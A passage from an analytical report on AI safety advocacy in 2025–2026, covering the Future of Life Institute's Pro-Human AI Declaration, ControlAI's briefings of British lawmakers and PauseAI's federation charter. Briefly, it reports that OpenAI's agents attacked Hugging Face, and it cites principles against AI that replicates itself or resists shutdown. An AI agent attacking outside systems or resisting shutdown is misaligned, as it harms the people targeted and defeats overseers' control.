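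The Statement on Superintelligence, another Future of Life Institute project, again made a demand, calling for a ban. Bannon, Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice signed it, according to The National's *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington* (2026). The heads of the leading AI companies did not, though several of them had warned of extinction in 2023.

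The statement's two conditions for lifting the ban, broad scientific consensus and strong public support, made it easier to sign. People can read the ban as permanent or as a delay of a few years, depending on how long they expect superintelligence to remain unsafe. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

*Pacing the Frontier* came from AI company employees, who can withhold their labour, so the same request is more of a threat from them than from outside campaigners. By September Amodei was also calling for companies to "pace the frontier". The shared phrase doesn't prove that he took it from the letter, and by then he had other reasons to want a slower race, including a summer of security incidents.

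His call ran into a legal obstacle that advocacy groups don't face when they coordinate a demand for a slowdown. According to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Amodei thought that companies might breach antitrust law if they agreed to slow down together, and that the American government would have to grant them a narrow waiver. A lawsuit already alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly.

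### How the Declaration came about

The Pro-Human AI Declaration took far more organising than the others. The fullest account is Nguyen's (2026) article for The Verge, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. About 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, and none knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union officials. Nguyen places the meeting in early January 2026, but the institute's documents date it to 26–28 January.

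Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had invited them. He had already tried the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan. The institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), describes several drafting workshops, after which the coalition met in New Orleans to ratify the text. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting but couldn't attend. She and Tegmark had been talking for months, and she told Nguyen that her union, "without knowing it", had developed guidelines for AI in schools that paralleled the institute's ideas.

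The institute left the AI industry out on purpose. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California had produced 23 principles for AI research, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed. Nine years later those men were competing to build the technology. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to take over any meeting they attend because of their size and money.

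Leaving the companies out made agreement easier, since nobody present stood to lose revenue from the text, but it also meant that nobody present could carry out most of it. The signatories could ask for an off-switch on powerful AI systems, but only a company can build one, and only a government can force the company to do so. It is debatable how much the companies' absence weakened the text, given how little the Asilomar principles had restrained the companies that endorsed them.

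Joe Allen of Humans First was surprised by how quickly people agreed. According to Nguyen, 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position. About five of the 90 people there did not, so the drafters didn't require unanimous approval.

### What the Declaration contains and omits

Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) groups the principles under five headings:

1. "Keeping Humans in Charge" has seven, including off-switches and a ban on systems that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown. The ban on superintelligence from October 2025 is here, with its two conditions almost unchanged.
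2. "Avoiding Concentration of Power" has six. They oppose AI monopolies and government bailouts for AI companies, and call for society to share the economic benefits.
3. "Protecting the Human Experience" has seven, most of them about children, family and chatbots. Companies would have to test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thinking before releasing them.
4. "Human Agency and Liberty" has six, including privacy, religious freedom and no legal personhood for AI.
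5. "Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies" has seven. The harshest is criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm or break rules protecting children.

The principles vary a lot in how much they would commit a lawmaker to. A legislator could turn the principle on labelling AI-generated content into a bill fairly directly, but would find almost nothing to put into law in "Genuine Value Creation", which calls for AI developers to prioritise real problems.

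The principles leave out several of the movement's most contentious subjects. They don't mention China or a treaty, on which Sanders and Bannon disagree. They also don't mention data centres, electricity or copyright. PauseAI endorsed the principles even though they don't include its main demand, a general pause on AI development. Allen told Nguyen that attendees had readily agreed that AI alone shouldn't control lethal weapons, but the closest principle covers only weapons of mass destruction.

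In the Future of Life Institute's document dated to the New Orleans meeting, the preamble about a "race to replace" humans is in the institute's own name. The signatories then agree "with the spirit" of the principles that follow. A church could therefore endorse the principles without accepting each one to the letter or agreeing with the institute's explanation of why they were necessary.

The first endorsers included Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the economist Daron Acemoglu. More than 40 organisations, from teachers' and actors' groups to the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, backed the text on its release, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. The institute at first told The Verge that they included the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation,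 but the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

The list of organisations has since grown to around 300 entries, including a few duplicates. It now includes a photographer, a travel site and a network searching for extraterrestrial intelligence. For a politician estimating how many voters support the Declaration, the teachers' union is a better guide than the number of entries.

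The event page names participants from the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation, but neither is among the endorsers. Staff of the Center for AI Safety and a representative of MIRI signed as individuals, but their organisations aren't listed. An organisation's absence from the list doesn't mean it refused to endorse the statement. Large organisations can take a long time to approve a joint statement, and an employee can agree with a text that the employer would rather not defend.

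### Why a long text could still gather signatures

Long texts should be hard to agree on, as an illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten groups are considering a text, and each accepts any given clause with probability 0.95, independently of the other groups and the other clauses. The chance that all ten accept one clause is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

With 34 clauses, the chance that all ten accept everything is

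0.95³⁴⁰ ≈ 0.00000003,

or about 1 in 37 million. Using the correct count of 33 clauses improves the odds only to about 1 in 22 million. Groups that agree on 95% of everything should almost never manage to sign the same long document.

The Declaration managed it mainly because, unlike the groups in the example, its signatories selected themselves. In the example, each group has a probability of 0.95³⁴, or about 17%, of accepting all 34 clauses. Drafters who needed ten such groups could find them by asking about 57 and publishing the names of those who agreed. By the same arithmetic, 300 endorsers would take about 1,700 invitations, which isn't many for a text that any organisation in the world can endorse online. Organisations that read the text and didn't endorse it aren't listed anywhere, so a long list of signatories shows that many groups accept the text, but not that most do.

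Drafting also changes the odds. If the ten groups deleted every clause that any of them rejected, they would still have about 20 of the 34 left. The Declaration's workshops gave the drafters a chance to cut some disputed clauses before New Orleans, which may be why it leaves out China and data centres. Agreement on one clause also makes agreement on another more likely, since a group that wants companies to be liable for defects probably also wants independent safety standards.

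Groups also sign texts containing clauses they don't much care about, in return for support on the clauses they do. Weingarten told Nguyen, roughly, that her union could have campaigned for child safety by itself, but could put only so much pressure on lawmakers. Those lawmakers would start to get nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some political opponents joined in. A teachers' union might well accept a principle about self-replicating AI to get that support. The text fits this explanation, since it has something for nearly every kind of signatory: religious liberty for the churches, chatbot rules for bereaved parents, a superintelligence ban for ControlAI. But the institute hasn't published a record of who proposed or conceded what, so the trading is an inference.

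At least one signatory had reservations. The Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people to control their own data, wrote in a note to its endorsement that the provisions on liability and on competition between AI companies would need more work. Those are two of the issues on which a legislator would most need details, but the signatories had postponed arguing about them until somebody tried to write a law.

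People who disagreed about policy affirmed one shared belief by signing the 22-word statement. The signatories of the longer Declaration had different priorities and endorsed each other's. A long text of this kind is more useful to a coalition whose members want to trade support, but it gives a politician less idea of what the signatories want first.

### Whether signing changed what groups said

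The Declaration's endorsers mostly kept its vocabulary in their later statements but went back to emphasising their own subjects. This suggests that signing the text did not commit them to a common message.

Ekō, a campaign group that targets large corporations, is the clearest example. Its executive director signed the Declaration, and Ekō then ran a public petition for it. The petition page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), opens with billionaires like Musk and Altman racing to conquer AI. It copies a long passage from the institute's preamble, including the phrase "amplify rather than diminish human potential". It adds complaints about energy and healthcare bills, which the Declaration doesn't mention, and omits the ban on superintelligence. Another version, Ekō's *Pro Human Declaration*, seeks a million signatures and lists the five headings as what each signer supports. People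 who sign it endorse "Keeping Humans in Charge" but may not have read what the Declaration says about off-switches.

Frank McCourt, the American businessman who founded Project Liberty, later proposed a five-point programme for "pro-human" AI. Football Club de Marseille's *OM : Frank McCourt élargit son combat aux géants de l’IA !* reported it because he owns the football club Olympique de Marseille. McCourt wanted people to control how they share their data, choose their own AI models and limit what AI agents may do for them. He also wanted verifiable safety rules and technology that adds to human abilities instead of replacing them. The last two points echo the Declaration, while Project Liberty was already working on the first. The programme as reported doesn't include a ban on superintelligence.

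Other endorsers were already interpreting the text differently when it came out. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, said in Hardin's press release that Silicon Valley and the federal government were engaged in a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America complained to Nguyen about the maldistribution of wealth and companies that put profit before protection. Both were explaining why they supported the same 33 principles. Under the theory of "conflationary alliances", the term "pro-human" would unite people partly because they understand it differently.

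Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue where Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". At most, they agreed on the text's demands. Sanders and Bannon disagreed in September about China, a subject the text had avoided.

This test is rough because it covers only a handful of groups, and campaigners who write their own petitions have obvious reasons to stress what their supporters care about. Shared phrases also can't always be credited to the Declaration. If Weingarten's union was already developing similar positions before she met Tegmark, it would have sounded somewhat similar without signing anything. But Musk founded xAI after asking everyone else to pause, which is hard to explain if signatures bind people at all tightly.

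The Declaration did give its backers something to organise around. The institute spent up to $8 million on advertisements in five states under the slogan "Protect What's Human". Its charitable status barred it from supporting candidates, so it could not directly turn the message into votes. Five days after the Declaration came out, the institute announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions. The directive addresses one of the Declaration's subjects, although the two sides had presumably begun negotiating it before the Declaration came out.

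The institute also polled 1,004 likely voters in February, asking them to choose between opposing statements, as described in Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). According to Hardin, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. The poll suggests that the wording is popular. It is much weaker evidence of whether voters would still agree after hearing an opponent describe the rules' drawbacks, and it doesn't show whether they had heard of the Declaration.

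### From a text to a standing coalition

On 15 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute brought many of the same people to Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly. The National's list of planned speakers included the Archbishop of San Francisco, the presidents of the AFL-CIO and the teachers' union, and legislators from both parties. The announced subjects included the environment, which is missing from the 33 principles.

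The Pro-Human AI Coalition launched the same day with more than 50 member organisations from technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The football site later put its membership at over 60. Unlike the Declaration, the coalition has staff and leaders. Tomicah Tillemann, who had signed the Declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute, became the coalition's chief executive. Other co-founders include McCourt and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

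The Pro-Human AI Coalition has a steering committee of five organisations:

- the Future of Life Institute;
- Project Liberty;
- Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder;
- Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec;
- Ergo Impact, whose co-founder Max Henderson also helped to found the coalition.

The members include policy institutes such as the Atlantic Council and Aspen Digital, along with Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. None is a union, church or parents' group, the kinds of signatories that made the Declaration remarkable. The members are more expert than the group in New Orleans and probably easier to coordinate.

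The coalition divides its work into five streams, including one that aligns members' efforts on state, federal and international policy and another that helps countries other than the United States and China work together. A third designs the architecture for safe and open AI systems, and a fourth tries to create demand for better AI products. The third and fourth are very different from a campaign to stop AI development, and none of the five descriptions mentions superintelligence.

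In the remaining stream, "Generating Narrative Intelligence", the coalition says it will develop campaigns using messages "proven to move people from concern to action". It doesn't explain in that description what would count as proof. If the testing is good, members may adopt the same wording because it works, which could make their messages more uniform than signing a joint statement does. The earlier research on imitation between movement groups suggests that this can happen without anyone giving orders. Their messages could also become less uniform if the tests show that parents and investors respond to different ones.

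The coalition's account of how it works describes uniting around a common mission and acting together, but sets out no duties for members. It doesn't require them to back a particular bill, use the tested messages or stay quiet when they disagree. Members therefore appear to have given up very little by joining. The coalition has the variety that Junk found helpful on prominent issues, but its stated aim of AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair" is not yet a proposal a legislator could vote for.

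## ControlAI: one organisation with one demand

ControlAI comes closer than any other AI safety group to the kind of centralised organisation that Gamson thought did best. According to lgonza, it had between 9 and 15 full-time employees in 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom lobbied British parliamentarians. It signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but its own lobbying focuses on superintelligence.

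ControlAI's strategy, which it calls the Direct Institutional Plan, is to design policies against superintelligence, then inform everyone involved in democratic decisions (including legislators, civil servants and journalists) and persuade them to take a stance. It first tested the plan in Britain.

### From a cold email to a public commitment

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, so it wrote to people who had never heard of it. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez recalls that she first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, which was slow. Writing to everyone else worked better than she expected. She estimates that 80–85% of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and few had staff with time to study it. She kept following up with people who didn't reply, which she says angered nobody, and tried to end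 each meeting by asking which colleague might be interested.

The briefing takes 45 minutes, usually with two ControlAI staff. García Martínez opens by showing the politician the 2023 sentence on extinction risk and letting them read the names of the scientists and company heads who signed it. If she claimed herself that AI could cause extinction, the politician would ask how she knows. Then she explains why the signatories are worried. Engineers train an AI system instead of writing its abilities line by line, so even they don't fully understand how it works.

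Companies have to show that bridges, medicines and aircraft are safe before the public uses them, and ControlAI argues that AI should meet a similar standard because it is comparably risky. Anyone who disagrees has to say either that the rules for those industries are excessive or that AI is different. García Martínez keeps about 80% of the pitch the same and experiments with the rest, preferably on parliamentary staff, who tell her frankly what they didn't understand.

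She then asks the politician to sign a statement, and ControlAI publishes the names. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for British politicians is milder than its reputation. Signatories say that eminent people have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, without asserting that risk themselves. They do say directly that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. The statement also calls for binding regulation that the government had already promised, so an MP from the governing party could sign without opposing official policy.

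ControlAI encourages signatories to speak publicly and to act in Parliament. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to complain that they could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do. García Martínez now raises practical next steps earlier.

### How the demand changed

By early 2026 ControlAI wanted more than its British statement asked for. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that as parliamentarians came to understand the problem, the conversations moved to prohibiting superintelligence for the foreseeable future. ControlAI's home page in August 2026, *Superintelligent AI*, presents prohibition as the solution and then advertises the support of over 125 British lawmakers. All of them signed a request for regulation, but only some have called for a ban.

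Politicians elsewhere get the stronger demand from the start. The *Campaign Statement* for Canada calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI adapted this text for Germany, but in April 2026 the German version still said that "Canada should negotiate" the ban. This small slip shows how closely ControlAI's national campaigns follow one template. A central staff can also strengthen its demand without a vote of members, which a federation might need.

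### Volunteers, creators and supporters

People follow ControlAI's script less closely the further they are from its payroll. ControlAI's website helps people write to their representatives, and by early 2026 more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages, according to Andrea. lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails in Britain led directly to between five and ten signatures, or at best about one per thousand emails. García Martínez thinks the emails also made MPs more willing to engage, which this estimate leaves out.

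Some volunteers meet their representatives in person. The Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, trains them to do this. A pack by one volunteer, Torres (2026), includes a one-page *Cheat Sheet* with a plan for a 30-minute meeting, memorable phrases, American polling figures to quote, replies to common objections and the closing request. ControlAI has no authority over what Torres tells a politician, and Torres combined its material with PauseAI's. Torres also credits some of the advice to "140+ congressional briefings", although ControlAI held those 140 briefings with British parliamentarians.

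ControlAI also briefs online creators and helps them produce videos about superintelligence. By January 2026 it had counted 14 such videos, from creators with more than 20 million subscribers combined, though that figure does not measure how many people watched. ControlAI calls this collaboration, which suggests that creators put the argument in their own words.

Politicians have the most freedom. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads ControlAI's British campaign, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). She told Ahmed that success for her would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in British AI. The statement doesn't mention investment, which some people who want to slow AI development would oppose.

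### Counting the supporters

ControlAI supplied nearly all the available figures. The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* took its total from a ControlAI blog post, and lgonza relied on ControlAI's reports and staff. Outsiders can check the published list of supporters but have no independent record of the meetings.

| Date | Result | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
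| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 UK parliamentarians briefed, of whom 1 in 3 became supporters | García Martínez |
| December 2025 | More than 100 UK supporters | ControlAI, reported by The Epoch Times |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices briefed | Andrea |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 UK supporters and more than 160 UK meetings | ControlAI, reported by lgonza |
| August 2026 | More than 125 UK and 30 Canadian supporters, and over 400 lawmakers briefed in four countries | ControlAI |

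About 48.5% of ControlAI's briefings succeeded, according to lgonza, who counted only politicians who weren't supporters before they met ControlAI and left out anyone who signed without a meeting. Dividing all 125 supporters by 160 meetings overstates the rate at more than three-quarters. At 48.5%, 160 meetings would have produced about 78 signatures, so the other 47 or so supporters must have signed some other way, possibly through colleagues. García Martínez says that once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, they began introducing colleagues, and the idea spread from one parliamentarian to the next.

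Briefings also seem to have become more persuasive. If the first 70 meetings produced about 23 signatures, roughly 60% of the next 90 must have produced one to bring the average up to 48.5%. The real improvement could be smaller, though, since some politicians briefed during the pilot may have signed months later.

The campaign grew from about two dozen supporters in May 2025 to 100 in December, or roughly 11 a month. In early 2026 García Martínez wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster". That was true of 2025, but from December to May the campaign gained about five supporters a month, and in August ControlAI still gave the total as over 125. Growth may have slowed because the most receptive politicians had already signed, or because ControlAI had turned its attention to legislation.

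lgonza compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and found it among the fastest, at 94 parliamentarians a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 in its first year, and Zero Hour, a small climate group, averaged 45. But lgonza starts the clock in December 2024, while García Martínez says that ControlAI began asking for signatures that September. Starting from September brings the rate down to 75 a year.

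The People's Pledge total also consisted entirely of MPs. ControlAI's 125 included 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and the rest were split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs. ControlAI recruited MPs less than half as fast as the People's Pledge did. That is still a lot for about three people who started with no contacts and were raising a subject most politicians had never considered.

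The results abroad are harder to turn into rates. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and ControlAI later reported more than 30 supporters there. But one Bloc Québécois MP signed on behalf of all the party's MPs, and a group signature is little evidence of how often a briefing persuades an individual. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* also lists Conservative MPs, an independent and several senators. In Germany, ControlAI listed a single supporter in April 2026.

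### What the signatures led to

A legislator can sign a statement about AI risk without being ready to legislate. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and lgonza could find no other sitting legislator who had signed anything similar before ControlAI's campaign. About a year later, Lieu told Politico that being scared of advanced AI wasn't enough and that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers keep a means of shutting their systems down. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which gave legislators a specific harm to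 point to.

ControlAI's British signatories haven't promised to vote for anything either, and 46 MPs would be about 7% of the House of Commons. lgonza credits the briefings with 20 public statements about extinction risk from superintelligence, so at most about one supporter in six had made one. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates that raised the threat, one of them on an international moratorium. Members repeatedly questioned ministers about their plans, but a debate only obliges a minister to reply. ControlAI probably deserves much of the credit for these discussions, since hardly any legislators had discussed the subject before.

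In March 2026 Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI, drafted an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill, with input from ControlAI. It would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI model in an emergency, and require a report on possible causes, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

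In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (sayerji, 2026), a blog post hostile to ControlAI, quotes TIME as reporting that the group wrote Sobel's bill and consulted on the one from Sanders and Casar. That is much better evidence of influence than the resemblance between the American bill and ControlAI's demand. But a politician can introduce a bill that nobody else has agreed to vote for.

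Changes in government policy are harder to find. Berger welcomed the new prime minister's decision to have an AI minister attend cabinet, but she didn't credit ControlAI with it and still asked for guardrails. ControlAI says it briefed the prime minister's office and presented it with a full draft bill. Otherwise it has mostly lobbied MPs and peers outside government, while the AI industry has lobbied ministers. According to lgonza, official records show that ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and roughly one with ControlAI from late 2024 to the end of 2025.

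ControlAI's reach in Washington was too small to explain much of the alarm that spread through Congress in September 2026. By May it had briefed 18 of the 535 members, though it had also met staff in more than 90 offices. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that dozens of lawmakers were promoting AI proposals and that their concern grew after the Anthropic researcher's resignation. One policy adviser told the paper that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. ControlAI may have prepared a few offices to react, but the episode looks more like Goldstone's account, in which a crisis matters more than how campaigners organise.

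### Objections to a single demand

A ban may be more than Congress will accept. The Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on weaker rules. Smaller proposals found supporters in both parties more easily. Besides the Kill Switch Act, these included the Frontier Act, under which outside auditors would assess AI developers and the commerce secretary could suspend work that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. By mid-September, however, even the smaller bills had not advanced beyond introduction.

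García Martínez replies that experienced people have underestimated politicians before. When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and their staff, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians later signed it. She wants much more evidence to give up a core message than to change a detail. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to hide the risk of extinction, but a weaker defence of the ban, because the British supporters signed a request for regulation. She is also willing to compromise, comparing policy to a building in which advocates should protect the load-bearing walls and give way over a windowsill. That won't satisfy critics who think the ban is unattainable.

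A fixed argument can also sound rehearsed, and García Martínez agrees that politicians, who hear from lobbyists constantly, distrust a polished performance. She chooses examples to suit the conversation, admits when a question is outside her expertise and accepts coffee even when time is short. She won't change the substance for different parties, because politicians compare notes and would notice. She also wants the argument to be simple enough for a supporter to repeat when a colleague asks why they signed. She cites the signatures as evidence that this works, and trusts them more than compliments because parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time.

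The most serious weakness of relying on one organisation is that an opponent can target everything it has been involved in with a single attack, as sayerji's post does. sayerji points out that ControlAI's only publicly named funder is Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also led an early investment round in Anthropic, and argues that the American bill would favour companies like Anthropic over developers who release their models openly. The accusation is doubtful, since the bill would also pause Anthropic's most advanced work. sayerji had to correct the post in November because it had claimed that ControlAI drafted the bill.

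Even so, opponents can now use the same story against bills in two countries. ControlAI is partly protected because it usually rests its case on what well-known scientists have said. It also told reporters about its part in the bills when they asked. But neither sponsor's press materials mentioned that role, and sayerji found no list of funders on ControlAI's website. García Martínez advises advocates to earn trust by being open about what they know and how sure they are, and ControlAI could apply that advice to its funding.

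## PauseAI: a federation with a common message, and its break with PauseAI US

PauseAI depends on volunteers in more than 15 countries. It doesn't pay most of them, so it can't dismiss them, whereas ControlAI pays nearly everyone who briefs politicians on its behalf. PauseAI spent the first half of 2026 setting up rules to hold its volunteers to a common message. That summer it broke publicly with PauseAI US, the American organisation that shares its name, although both wanted the same treaty.

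### From a chat server to a federation

Joep Meindertsma recruited PauseAI's first members on Discord, an online chat service, and held weekly calls with them. Some then started groups in their own countries by handing out flyers or writing to politicians. Da Rui and Fournes write that luck played a part, in their mid-2026 fundraising post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. A group could collapse when its one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away, and some groups did.

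PauseAI has been a registered foundation since February 2024. That May, it coordinated protests in 13 countries. In 2025 it announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute, advertised four paid jobs and claimed more than 600 members, with chapters in 13 countries. By mid-2026 it had more than 15 national groups, and about 200 people were applying to volunteer each month.

All these figures are PauseAI's own. The number of countries has not risen much since 2025, so recent growth has probably come mostly from existing chapters. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll, and it started ten local groups in about six months. The applications are harder to interpret because PauseAI says newcomers arrive faster than it can take them in, but gives no figure for how many stay.

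Until late 2025, a leadership team of around twenty people set PauseAI's direction, and different members attended each meeting. That December, a small paid executive team began to replace it. Maxime Fournes, who had spent two years building the French chapter without pay, became chief executive, and Meindertsma now sits on the board that oversees him. Chapter leaders and senior volunteers advise the executive team through a council. Members can now see who makes the decisions, as Freeman recommended, but the chapters don't appoint the executives.

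PauseAI did all this on less than $600,000 in three years, or about $200,000 a year. The Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024 alone, according to a reply under the fundraising post, so it gets through PauseAI's entire three-year budget in about two weeks. An earlier PauseAI roadmap had imagined budgets of €1.2 million and more. In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes asked for:

- $300,000 a year to survive, with the executive team and two training conferences;
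- about $1 million a year to add staff, including a policy director and two regional organisers, and to start chapters in Asia;
- about $3.5 million a year for five regional organisers, paid advertising campaigns and roughly ten times as much support for chapters.

Just to survive, PauseAI would have to spend one and a half times what it spent in an average year, and it was due to run out of money in October 2026. Some chapters were worse off. PauseAI Global, the central organisation, could fund PauseAI UK only until the end of June, according to a comment on *One year of PauseAI UK*.

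### What the charter fixes

PauseAI adopted its federation charter on 26 March 2026. In the charter, PauseAI Global (2026) commits the federation to asking for a pause, and to denying that it opposes technology or wants AI development to stop for good. The charter also promises to respect the "sovereignty" of local groups and chapters, but they can't change the message.

Every PauseAI chapter adopts the same mission statement, core values, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct, and can add to these documents but not contradict them. PauseAI also bans every chapter from breaking the law. Chapters decide almost everything else, including which politicians to approach and which campaigns to run in their own country. The central team coordinates international campaigns and protects the PauseAI name.

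The charter distinguishes local groups from more established chapters. A local group can be an informal gathering, but its country's lead or the central organising director must approve it before PauseAI will list it or give it resources. To become a chapter, a group must show that it can keep a core team together and sustain a campaign. Chapters get more help and take on more responsibility for PauseAI's reputation.

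PauseAI's earlier organisation pages describe a looser arrangement. It used to expect national groups to have their own websites, social media accounts and legal entities. The founder of a new group would announce it on Discord, contact a central oversight team and adapt a logo from a shared template. PauseAI expected these groups to follow its strategy but modify it for their country.

| Matter | Earlier arrangement | Arrangement in 2026 |
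|---|---|---|
| Message | Groups follow the central strategy and adapt it | Chapters can add to the common documents but not contradict them |
| Name | Groups make their own version of the logo | Chapters use the name under a licence that PauseAI Global can revoke |
| Websites and accounts | National groups typically run their own | PauseAI Global is taking ownership, but had not finished by mid-2026 |
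| Press | National groups handle their own outreach | Local groups pass requests to the national team, which passes important ones to the communications director |

A chapter that breaks the rules can lose the PauseAI name and, once PauseAI Global owns the websites and accounts, those too. Previously, the centre could stop a group's grants and coaching but had no obvious way to take over a website the group had built. Da Rui and Fournes say they want this power so that PauseAI can grow quickly without its values changing, and that they don't intend to micromanage anyone.

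The power would work best against the weakest chapters. A chapter with its own staff, donors and legal entity could carry on under another name, while a few volunteers who had lost their website and mailing list might give up. Zald and Ash's research suggests that strict rules about the message also risk causing splits. PauseAI reduces that risk by requiring agreement mainly from its chapters. Individual members sign a code of conduct but can join for almost any reason.

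### How the message holds in practice

A maths teacher who helped found PauseAI Australia estimated, in a comment under the fundraising post, that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. The chapter still focuses its core message to politicians and journalists on extinction. If somebody raises data centres, its volunteers try to stick to the facts and then bring the conversation back to extinction.

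This is one organiser's guess about one chapter, but it shows where PauseAI applies message discipline. Volunteers can care about whatever they like, but those who meet politicians are supposed to talk about extinction. Another Australian volunteer spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician and found the first meeting demoralising. The chapter now shares sample emails, and an experienced volunteer can accompany a beginner or take the meeting for them. This helps nervous volunteers and probably makes the message more consistent.

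A critic quoted in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* objected that many people in PauseAI were trying to unite every kind of opponent of AI. The Australian estimate suggests the critic was at least right about who joins. Whether those recruits change the message depends on how well each chapter manages the people who speak for it.

Some chapters seem to manage it less well. One person who joined the London march in February 2026 complained that a PauseAI speaker had not mentioned extinction, and that campaigns aimed at British MPs had left it out too. An Australian volunteer replied that a colleague would raise this with the other chapters. In *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, Shapira (2026) announced that PauseAI UK's next big march was called the March Against AI Extinction. Nothing shows that the complaint led to the name.

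PauseAI also deliberately leaves extinction out of its opening pitch. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with employment and tries to lead people to catastrophic risk. The French chapter held demonstrations in three cities, recruited six partner organisations and collected more than seventy personal testimonies. The campaign needs the people it reaches to go on to worry about extinction, but Da Rui and Fournes don't report how many did.

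The demand also varies by chapter. The German chapter briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and published a statement, signed by 152 professors, asking the government to support "red lines" for AI. PauseAI UK organised an open letter, signed by 60 policymakers, to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. TIME's article about the letter established that the company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, the company gave the institute early access to the next major version. The letter may have contributed, although Google could also have had its own reasons.

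A statement on red lines is easier to sign than a demand for a pause. Da Rui and Fournes are comfortable with this because they see the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would back a better means. They still think a movement needs one clear demand to organise around, and they leave most policy details to groups like ControlAI, which works closely with the German chapter.

PauseAI first tested whether its chapters could act together when India hosted an international AI summit in early 2026. Twelve chapters took part, and supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. Each chapter chose the recipients, and supporters used a tool that produces a personalised message in under a minute. The tool also gave PauseAI its first reliable count of campaign participants. The total shows that the federation can coordinate, but it doesn't measure whether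 the emails changed any recipient's mind.

Volume might still matter to politicians who already agree. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI at its Brussels conference that she shared its position but needed more public support. Da Rui and Fournes base their case for the movement on this problem, arguing that ControlAI can convince a politician in a meeting but that the politician still won't act unless voters give them a reason to.

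### Two organisations with one name

PauseAI US developed under the looser arrangement. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist, led the first PauseAI protest in the United States in 2023. Elmore (2024) told donors in *AMA* that by December 2024 PauseAI US had its own charitable status and no longer needed another charity to receive donations for it. She therefore had board-level responsibilities and her own donors well before PauseAI wrote its charter.

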